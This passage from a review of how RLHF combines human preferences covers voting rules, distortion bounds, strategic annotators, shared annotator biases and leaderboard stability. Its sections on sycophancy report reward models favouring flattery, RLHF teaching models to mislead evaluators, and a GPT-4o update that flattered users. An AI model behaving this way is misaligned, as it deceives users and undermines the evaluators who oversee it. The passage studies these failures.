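Suppose 60% of annotators like both features and give accuracy three times the weight of length, while 40% only want short answers. Everyone prefers response 6 to response 5. But a Bradley–Terry fit to all the pairs gives length a weight of about 0.22 and accuracy about 0.09, so response 6 scores lower. The long responses are also the accurate ones, and the fit credits most of their popularity to length. One unanimous pair with a tiny difference between its members has little influence on the weights. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, noticed a wrong parameter value in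 the original proof, which doesn't affect the result. The numbers here avoid it.)

A large neural network isn't limited to two features, and when scores are unconstrained, the Borda count respects unanimity. But Nasipuri and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed the failures also occur when rewards are polynomials of any fixed degree. The same work found that spreading the comparisons evenly over all directions in the feature space can restore Pareto optimality, but majority consistency still fails.

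Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a weighted sum could place there without contradicting any unanimous judgement, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. The guarantee holds only if each annotator's ranking can be represented by some weighted sum, and the rule needs to know which response the majority prefers in every pair. Nasipuri and colleagues drop the first requirement by letting each response's score deviate from the weighted sum, then looking for the smallest total deviation that satisfies the axioms. These deviations exist only for responses in the dataset, so a new response is scored by the weighted sum alone, which can still violate the axioms. On real data with individual labels, a version designed to reduce this problem produced about 16% fewer violations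 than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

### How much average satisfaction is at stake

Axioms show whether a rule can fail, but not how much people lose when it does. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss as distortion, the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average a method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest. The paper assumes that each person has a satisfaction u between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the response they like more.

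This randomness reveals something about the strength of preferences, but not enough. With β = 5, someone who likes A better by 0.1 chooses it 62% of the time, while someone who likes B better by a full point chooses B 99% of the time. The second preference is ten times as strong but moves the probability only about four times as far from 50%. If 80% of people are like the first person and 20% are like the second, A and B almost exactly tie, although B is better by 0.12 on average.

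Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With several comparisons per person, the same limit applies to methods, including RLHF, that meet a mild condition about responses that lose to all others. For the Borda count, earlier work proved only that distortion grows no faster than β². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) reduced this bound to exactly twice the lower limit and proved the same bound for Copeland. Both results assume that β is at least 1 and that a very large number of voters submit full rankings with the same kind of randomness.

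| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower limit on distortion | Upper bound for Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

A distortion of 2.53 means that average satisfaction could be as low as 40% of the maximum possible. The guarantee gets worse as people's choices become less noisy, because people who always choose their favourite reveal nothing about how much they prefer it. Both upper bounds are close to the true worst case when β is large, so distortion gives little basis for choosing between Borda and Copeland.

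These figures for Borda apply when training places no limit on how far the model can move from its reference model. In practice, RLHF and DPO keep the model close to the reference, and Gölz and colleagues found that distortion can then grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair aren't sampled independently, no bound in terms of β exists.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lower limit in both settings, no matter how the pairs are sampled. It treats alignment as a game in which two players each choose a mixture of responses and score the difference between their win rates. The trained model follows an equilibrium mixture, one that no other permitted mixture beats on average. This is an advantage in the worst case, but it doesn't guarantee better results for every population. In the 55/45 example, Nash learning without a reference model would always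 give A, even if the 55% barely prefer it and the 45% hate it.

### When a minority looks like an error

A robust method removes data that doesn't fit the rest, and a minority's judgements often don't fit. Nguyen and colleagues admit that their methods "may inadvertently filter out minority groups" by mistaking them for outliers or adversaries. But they say the algorithm records the entries it changes, so developers can review these, identify the minority, and account for its preferences, for instance by describing the group in the prompts used for fine-tuning.

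This record is much less informative than the reply suggests, because it lists the altered pairs without identifying the people behind them. For the two groups from the previous section, whose mixture raised the matrix rank to 4, one possible repair raises A's win share against B from 46% to 75%. A reviewer would see one altered pair, although the groups disagree about the winner in four of the six pairs. The record would not show that 40% of annotators share a different ranking.

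A minority can also lose without any visible sign. In the 55/45 example, the logit matrix for three responses can't have a matrix rank above 2, so nothing needs repair, but the Copeland step still gives 45% of annotators their last choice.

To find a minority, the reviewer would need the original judgements, labelled by annotator, to check whether the same people made the unusual ones. Even that wouldn't distinguish a minority from a coordinated attack, because both consist of people who agree with one another and differ from everyone else. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest using the flagged comparisons to identify "responders with malicious intent" and stop them from taking part. A developer who did this before the review could also exclude the minority from future data.

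They also suggest separating the population into groups first and repairing each group's matrix separately, which addresses the cause of the problem but requires more than pooled comparisons. If half the annotators rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank B, C, A and half rank A, C, B, so pooled comparisons can't distinguish these two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone can't identify the types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Several comparisons from each annotator can serve the same purpose if they are linked to that annotator.

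Methods designed to respect disagreement can have a similar weakness. In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) aim to preserve minority views, noting that annotators disagree on 39% of the examples in MultiPref. Their method first estimates a consensus, ignoring anyone whose judgements are further from it than a cut-off based on the typical spread. If three of five annotators give identical judgements, the typical spread is zero, so the other two don't count towards the consensus. A later step brings them back in, with weights that depend on how close each person is to that consensus. Pan and colleagues then score the trained model on contested pairs by how close its preference is to 50%. This sensibly rewards neutrality, but a model with no preference between two responses doesn't necessarily give the minority the one it wants.

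Siththaranjan and colleagues propose measuring disagreement instead of removing it. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible scores, and a wide range is a sign that some hidden factor affects the judgements. They tested this on a public dataset in which annotators judged half the response pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Scoring each response near the bottom of its range cut this to 13.4% with one version of the method and 20.3% with another. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to about 66%. This cautious scoring suits safety, where one serious objection should often be enough to reject a response, but on matters of taste it would favour bland answers that nobody dislikes.

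### Why misreporting pays

People who understand the Borda count can gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the 55/45 example, the majority wants A but gets B. If everyone in the majority claims to rank the responses A, C, B, then B's Borda count falls from 1.45 to 0.90 and A wins with 1.10. A would still win if only about two thirds of the majority lied. The minority can respond by claiming to rank the responses C, B, A. C then wins with 1.45, even though every annotator thinks it is worse than B.

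Annotators like these want a good result by their own standards, so they aren't hostile voters in the earlier sense. Paid workers with no stake in the model have little reason to act this way, but customers, volunteers and campaigners might.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences when rewards are weighted sums of known features. In one example, annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second. Response A has half a unit of each feature, while response B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both annotators are honest, A wins because it has the higher total reward, and annotator 1 gets 0.5. By pretending to dislike the second feature, annotator 1 can make B win and get 0.75. In the worst case, a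 single dishonest annotator can drive average satisfaction almost to zero by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

A method is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule that can select three or more outcomes must always follow the same voter's preferences. That voter's favourite may be worthless to everyone else, while another response is nearly perfect for all of them.

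Their own method escapes this limit by adding an assumption and accepting a small incentive to lie:

1. It estimates each annotator's feature weights from that person's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the annotators' weights.
3. It chooses the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

Using the median removes the benefit of exaggerating, because an annotator whose weight for a feature is already below the median can't lower the median by reporting an even smaller weight. If each annotator's comparisons cover the possible behaviours well, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator.

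The added assumption is that the model can set every feature independently of the others. This is hard to satisfy with language, where more detail usually means more length. If features are linked, an annotator may be able to get a result they prefer on one feature by lying about their preference on another.

The method also ignores how strongly people feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that its loss of average satisfaction disappears as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, but their proof relies on the median and mean converging, which they don't do in a skewed population. Suppose 80% of students give information about the Pell Grant a weight of −0.1 and 20% give it a weight of +1. The mean is +0.12, so including the information is better on average. But the median stays at −0.1 no matter how many students take part, so the chatbot leaves it out. The method limits the influence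 of liars, but also that of honest people with unusually strong needs.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also describe an approach by Hao and Duan that encourages honesty by giving more weight over time to the most accurate annotators. This doesn't work for disagreements about values, because they have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy.

### Choosing a rule, a floor or separate models

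The smallest change is to keep a single ranking but choose the rule for combining preferences openly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), for example, learns a reward model for each annotator, then combines their preferences with an explicit voting rule. People can see this rule and object to it, whereas ordinary reward training applies the Borda count implicitly. Developers can also compute the result under several rules and examine cases where the winner changes. But Arrow's theorem still applies, and whichever rule they choose, some people will get a model they didn't want.

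Another option is MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. It trains the model to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible, which would help the low-income students. If the developer knew how satisfied everyone was, it would also choose the response with the higher average in both versions of the 55/45 example. But comparisons don't provide that information. Adding five points to all of one group's Bradley–Terry scores leaves its choices unchanged but can change which group appears worst off. The developer therefore has to decide where each group's scale begins. The approach also gives great power to whichever group is hardest to please. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that MaxMin-RLHF is also vulnerable to the lie described earlier,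 in which an annotator pretends to dislike a feature.

Giving different groups different answers, such as A for the 55% and B for the 45%, avoids many of these conflicts. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one model that takes into account which groups a user belongs to, including overlapping ones. As data accumulate, every group gets the best distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved possible for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the model is free to give it, distortion within that group approaches 1, meaning no loss. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. Both losses are much smaller than the worst-case bounds allow.

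The guarantee requires more comparisons when groups are small. For four responses and ten groups, the smallest containing 10% of users, the theorem requires about 2.3 million. With that many, the developer can be 95% confident that no fixed alternative beats the model by more than 55 to 45 within the smallest group. In practice, far fewer may be enough. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, both in training and afterwards. People within a group can still disagree, and if membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before.

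Separate answers suit matters of taste, such as coffee, where one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else's. They don't settle what a model should refuse to do, because the people harmed by a dangerous answer may not be the ones who asked for it. They also don't help users who prefer something bad for them. In the earlier medicine example, a model tailored to the annotators who liked the friendly reply would still tell them to double the dose.

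## Can aggregation correct errors that most annotators share?

Aggregation can't correct an error that annotators share, because shared errors agree with each other just as well as correct judgements do. Suppose response i has a true score of w_i, but something about it, such as its length, makes annotators judge it as if its score were w_i + b_i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they prefer i to j is then

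P_ij = σ( (w_i + b_i) − (w_j + b_j) )

Unbiased annotators would produce exactly the same probabilities if the true scores were w_i + b_i. Every possible dataset is therefore equally likely in the two cases, and no method that sees only the comparisons can tell them apart, however many it has. The sums w_i + b_i are identifiable, apart from a constant, but the true scores aren't. (A bias that raises every score equally does no harm.)

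For example, let A be a short, correct answer, B a long, well-formatted answer with a mistake in it, and C a short, useless one:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shared bias | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Score that annotators act on | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 |

Annotators would prefer A to B 65% of the time without the bias, but with it they prefer B 60% of the time, and B ranks first. The logits for B over A and A over C are 0.4 and 1, which add up to the 1.4 for B over C, so loop checking doesn't detect the error. The logit matrix still has rank 2, so RORATRON doesn't correct the error either. Collecting more data makes this error more likely. With ten comparisons of A and B, B wins a majority about 63% of the time, and with a thousand it practically always does.

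Adding more annotators doesn't help either, because their errors aren't independent. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) notes that independence requires errors to come from mistakes or inattention, not from systematic reactions to the content. Working conditions could also create a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress may push annotators' preferences in one direction, which averaging wouldn't remove even if the annotators worked independently. The paper offers no measurements, so this is still a hypothesis.

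### Second opinions and false confidence

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyzed what happens when a developer keeps asking new reviewers whether a label is right. Suppose an unbiased reviewer supports a correct label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time, but a shared bias can raise support for the wrong label to 73% as well. A label starts with a 60% chance of being right, and 15 of 20 reviewers support it. A formula that treats the reviewers as independent gives a chance above 99.99% that the label is right. If the bias has a 50% chance of being present, the label's chance of being right is still about 60%, and adding more reviewers of the same kind won't change that.

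Adding a different kind of reviewer can resolve the deadlock if the bias, relative to accuracy, is stronger or weaker in them than in the other reviewers. The calculation also requires the strength of the bias for each kind. In simulations that supplied this information and penalised errors heavily, modelling the bias reduced the share of tasks in which a wrong label was accepted. This happened in all six settings, and in one the share fell from 15.2% to 4.5%.

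Estimating reliability from the comparisons doesn't correct shared errors either. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, learned a reliability parameter for each of several language-model judges, much as am-ELO does for people. The parameters closely tracked how rarely a judge's preferences formed cycles. But a judge that always picks the longer answer never forms a cycle, so it could be rated reliable despite its bias.

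### How strong are the biases?

The largest recent dataset on style comes from Compar:IA, the French government's counterpart to Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 127,000 votes on 116 models, controlling for which models were competing and for several other features of the text. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which turns an even contest into about 53 to 47. The same difference in length raised the odds by 8%. When both answers were fairly short, the effect of length was larger, at 45%, or about 59 to 41. These are associations, and a longer answer may win because it is more complete.

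The effects also differ between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest preference for longer responses, and *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes on general arena websites didn't favour polite answers, although other preference datasets did. A correction estimated on one dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

Rewriting the same answer in a different style is a better test of bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness). Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the versions that exaggerated the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36). In ordinary training data, some of these features were more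 common in the chosen responses. When only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The contrast is evidence that annotators don't cause all of the reward models' biases. Some stylistic features may be common in good answers without being the reason people prefer those answers, and a reward model can learn to reward the features themselves. Lists were an exception, since the reward models' preference for them mostly matched people's.

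The evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is also mixed. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the more flattering answer only about half the time. But Sharma and colleagues, cited in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), found that annotators favoured answers matching the user's beliefs even after accounting for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

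They proved that if the Bradley–Terry model holds and comparisons are unlimited, the reward favours agreement exactly when the average logit of an agreeing response's win probability against a corrective response is positive. The average is taken over all such pairs. A simple majority isn't enough. For example, if an agreeing response beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but beats a tenth only 1% of the time, the average logit is about −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

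Picking the highest-scoring of several responses then made the tested model more sycophantic on questions where agreement received a higher reward, and less sycophantic on the others.

Annotators can share a bias because they miss the same hard-to-see errors, even if they have no preference for style. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that models could exploit the gap between what is good and what people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by giving people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF did not make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

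### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions, and OpenAI began a full rollback four days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the data were, may have combined to cause the problem. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses"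 and had probably amplified the shift.

The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests of behaviour, though none specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called this the wrong call.

The account gives no figures or experiment isolating the thumbs ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much those ratings contributed. The warning came from people who judged the model by a different standard. The trial still shows the difficulty with shared bias, because if users generally liked the agreeable answers, a larger trial would only have made the favourable result more certain.

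### Correcting for a known bias

If a developer knows which feature causes the bias, the simplest remedy is style control, which Li and colleagues introduced on Arena in 2024. It adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

Probability that i beats j = σ( w_i − w_j + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + … )

Each Δ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or the amount of bold text, and each γ is that feature's estimated effect. Ranking by w compares the models as if their answers had the same style.

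This requires each model to have many answers in different styles. It doesn't work on a single set of responses like A, B and C, where every response has its own score and a fixed length. The comparisons determine only the sum w_i + γ × length_i, so they can't separate quality from length. The same problem applies to the fifteen responses to one prompt in *CURATRON*.

Even with enough data, the developer has to decide whether the effect of style is a bias or part of what makes an answer good. On Compar:IA, controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten positions (see "How stable are public model rankings built from votes?"). Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether this brought the ranking closer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. For the 38 models they could match, the correlation with the index fell from 0.72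 to 0.70 with formatting control and to 0.64 with the full set of controls. The first drop is well within chance variation, but neither result is evidence of an improvement. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on pairs that target the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the exaggerated version of an answer was always labelled as worse. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs, with little change in their general performance. The method requires someone to decide beforehand that a feature is undesirable.

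To reduce sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a suitable penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. To apply the penalty, the developer has to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

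### Known answers, experts and tools

Developers can measure a bias directly by planting comparisons with known answers. Suppose a developer plants 200 pairs, and the longer response is correct in half of them. Annotators choose correctly 80% of the time when the correct response is longer, but only 60% of the time when it is shorter. The log-odds of a correct choice are 1.39 and 0.41. Half their sum, 0.90, is the effect of correctness on annotators' choices, and half their difference, 0.49, is the effect of length. The developer can then subtract 0.49 from the longer response's log-odds advantage in similar pairs. With one judgement per pair, the 95% confidence interval for the length effect runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so a precise correction needs more pairs.

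The planted pairs must include cases where the answer that annotators are biased toward is wrong. Ordinary attention checks mostly catch careless people, and someone who always prefers the longer answer will pass any check in which the longer answer is correct. The pairs must also resemble the rest of the data, because a length bias measured on arithmetic questions may not apply to medical advice. Planted pairs can't be made for questions of taste, which have no known correct answers.

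Experts can supply correct answers where most annotators can't. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a large preference dataset, found pairs that people without specialist knowledge couldn't easily judge. But expertise helps only if it covers the error in question, and experts may share other biases with everyone else. Hiring experts also doesn't settle every comparison, since those in MultiPref often disagreed with each other.

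Tools can help by checking something that annotators can't see, for instance by running a program to test whether it works. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that language models with tools are far more efficient than people at judging mathematics and code, but also that different language models had strong biases of their own. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, far more often than people did. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people evaluate AI suggestions, found that substantive errors could go unnoticed even with human adjudication.

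### When some annotators are more biased than others

One partly correct reply to the argument at the start of this section is that a bias is rarely equally strong in everyone, and the differences show up in the data. Suppose annotator k judges response i as if its score were w_i + c_k b_i, where c_k is their susceptibility to the bias. In the example with A, B and C, suppose c_k is 0.5 for half the annotators and 1.5 for the other half. The first half see B's score as 0.9 and narrowly prefer A, while the second half see it as 1.9 and prefer B 71% of the time. If the developer knows who made each judgement, they can see this disagreement about B, and across many prompts they would find that such disagreement correlates with response length.

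The data still don't show which annotators are unbiased. Adding t × b_i to every true score and subtracting t from every c_k leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With t = 0.5, the first half look unbiased and B's true score appears to be 0.9. With t = 1, the two halves look biased in opposite directions and B's score appears to be 1.4, which puts it first. The comparisons can therefore reveal what people disagree about, but not how much of the bias they all share. Trusting the least susceptible people wouldn't be safe either, because if the two values of c were 1 and 2, even the less biased half would prefer B. The same pattern would appear if nobody were biased and some people valued detail more than others.

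Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use such differences to separate quality from confounders, which are other influences that affect many judges at once. Their judges are language models, not people. The method has three main steps:

1. It computes how the judges' scores vary together, using the inverse of their covariance matrix.
2. It splits this matrix into a sparse part, which describes direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, which describes influences on many judges. Robust PCA makes a similar split, but of a table of responses.
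3. It treats the strongest shared influence as quality and the others as confounders, then combines the scores accordingly.

The third step fills in the missing information with an assumption. If nearly all the judges respond more strongly to length than to correctness, the method will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify the right factor when the assumption is doubtful. This is another known-answer check, and it works only if those ratings are free of the same bias.

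The tests of CARE used 11 to 20 small language models as judges. The largest improvement was on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot responses, where the average error was 26.8% lower than with majority voting and about 9% lower than with simple averaging of the scores. CARE was also less sensitive to some superficial changes. For example, adding a fake citation to an answer moved the judges' average score by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, but moved CARE's combined score by 0.23.

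Results on pairwise preferences varied more. On Chatbot Arena data, accuracy rose from 55.1% with averaging to 58.0% with one version of CARE and 56.4% with another. On SHP, a dataset of preferences between comments replying to the same Reddit post, accuracy was 63.4% with averaging, 54.3% with the first version and 69.5% with the second. Without reference answers, a developer could not have been sure which version to use. The reference answers for the Arena data were visitors' votes, so higher accuracy there means closer agreement with those visitors, including any preference for style they share.

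## How stable are public model rankings built from votes?

Even if a developer accepts visitors' votes as the standard, style preferences included, a public leaderboard only partly shows which models visitors like best. It separates strong models from weak ones, but the order among the top models often depends on chance, on who voted, and on which models the site showed them.

Arena is the best-known public model ranking built from votes. Developers use it to evaluate and design their models, as Huang, Shen and colleagues note in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025). The main text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

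### From votes to positions

Arena fits one Bradley–Terry score per model and stretches the scores onto the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings. If one model leads another by d points, its predicted share of wins is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, and one unit of the score w is about 174 points. Arena fixed the scale by giving an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114.

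A tie counts as half a win for each side. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, consider it more natural to use the Davidson model, which gives ties their own probability. Arena's *FAQ* defends Bradley–Terry as well proven, quick to compute and easy to extend with features such as those for style control.

The leaders are usually close. In early September 2026 the top three had scores of 1,507, 1,505 and 1,504, according to a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The gap isn't always so small. In mid-October the leader was 18 points clear, as 杨 (2026), in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, reported. But even 18 points is a slight preference:

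| Lead | Where it occurred in 2026 | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | first over second, early September | 50.3% |
| 7 points | first over second, 22 November | 51.0% |
| 18 points | first over second, mid-October | 52.6% |
| 34 points | first over fifteenth, 22 November | 54.9% |
| 222 points | first over Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, 22 November | 78.2% |

Distinguishing a two-point lead from a tie would take around 100,000 direct comparisons of the two models. In September the leader had 27,189 votes across all its opponents, so its score had a margin of error of ±5 points. The runner-up had 72,099 votes and a margin of ±4, and the third-place model, which had just joined, had 2,906 votes and a margin of ±11.

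Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's position. A model's best possible position is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one more than the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. For the rounded September figures, this rule puts the leader anywhere from first to at least sixth, and the newcomer anywhere from first to at least eleventh. The rule can overstate the uncertainty in rank, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the scores is clear.

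### Removing a handful of votes

Confidence intervals describe how much the scores would vary if Arena drew a fresh sample of votes. Huang and colleagues asked a different question: how few of the existing votes would someone have to remove to change the result? There are far too many subsets to try, so they use a shortcut:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Take the closest pair of models with one inside the top k and the other outside it.
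3. Estimate how much the gap between them would shrink without each vote, using the slope of the fitted scores with respect to that vote's weight.
4. Remove the votes with the largest effect, refit the scores exactly and see whether the two models have swapped. If they haven't, try the next pair.

Any vote can be removed, including one between two models other than the pair whose order is reversed. A vote has the most influence when its result is surprising, such as a strong model losing to a weak one. The exact refit guarantees that every reported reversal happens. The estimate can miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would also reverse the order, so the true minimum may be lower than the reported one. On about 50,000 votes, the check takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

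| Human votes | Total | Removed to change first place | Removed to change the group tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (web programming) | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models in 43rd and 45th place. Without them, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview for first place. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

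The two models were almost exactly tied, though, so their order should be easy to reverse. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing one surprising loss raises the score by about 0.15 points, so two removals can only reverse a gap of about a third of a point. Arena's margin of error for a model with that many votes is about ±9 points, so anyone who read the intervals would already have treated the two models as equal. The problem also occurs outside chatbot rankings. When Huang and colleagues ran the same check on 109,892 NBA games, removing 17 changed the top team.

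They anticipated this reply and repeated the test on positions calculated from intervals, where every model that isn't clearly worse than another one shares first place. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, still changed the group at the top of Chatbot Arena. This result is stronger but has a similar explanation. Two intervals either overlap or they don't, so a model whose interval just misses the leader's will join the group after a tiny change. On Search Arena, changing the group took fewer removals than changing the single leader. These changes matter little to a reader who treats the edge of the group as approximate.

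The percentages also make the rankings look more fragile than they are, because the total includes all the votes on other models. If the runner-up had 10,000 votes on 22 November, removing roughly 100 to 150 well-chosen votes would have closed the seven-point lead. That is less than 0.002% of the 9.2 million votes, a smaller share than in the two-vote case, although the lead is about twenty times as large.

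Losing votes at random does much less damage than losing the most influential ones. Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random 100 times, and the leader kept first place in 77 of the trials. On every other dataset, the leader kept first place in all 100. The worst-case check also identifies the votes that matter most, so someone can read them. When the researchers had a language model review the two decisive votes, it rated both as unlike what a typical user would choose.

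MT-Bench had the most stable ranking, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully designed questions may be the reason. But it also ranks only six models, and fewer models usually means wider gaps between them, which would also make the ranking more stable. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### When different people judge the same answers

Tests that remove votes use only the people who happened to vote, whereas Jha compared how different groups judged the same answers. On MultiPref comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time and gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting cases where only one group saw a tie. On 246 similarly clear-cut items from MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts picked opposite winners on 8.5% and gave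 different verdicts on 30.5%.

Yet in both datasets, the two groups' judgements produced the same ranking of six models. Individual reversals partly cancel out when averaged. On MultiPref, switching groups moved a model's win rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Four of the five gaps between neighbouring models were larger than that standard deviation, at 11.1, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.5 points, while the other was 0.8. Jha estimates a 38% chance that the closest pair would have swapped, so the identical rankings involved some luck.

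Larger leaderboards pack more models into the same range of win rates. Jha calculated the probability that a change of annotators would displace at least one model, assuming evenly spaced models and independent, normally distributed shifts:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

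Jha supports this calculation by noting that resampling the real comparisons also displaced a model 28% of the time. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table assumes equal gaps and the real ones were very unequal. With the real gaps, the same formula gives a probability of about 60%. The figure for ten models is therefore uncertain, and halving the assumed shifts would lower it to about 34%. For twenty models, the conclusion hardly changes, because halving the shifts still gives about 98%.

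The size of the shift is more informative than the displacement of one model among twenty, which may not matter to anyone. Between evenly matched models, a shift of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to about 13 points on Arena's scale, which was the gap between fifth and fourteenth place on 22 November. The conversion is rough, and Arena's visitors aren't MultiPref's crowdworkers. But if a different group of voters would shift scores by a similar amount, more votes from the current group wouldn't reveal it, and the published intervals don't account for it.

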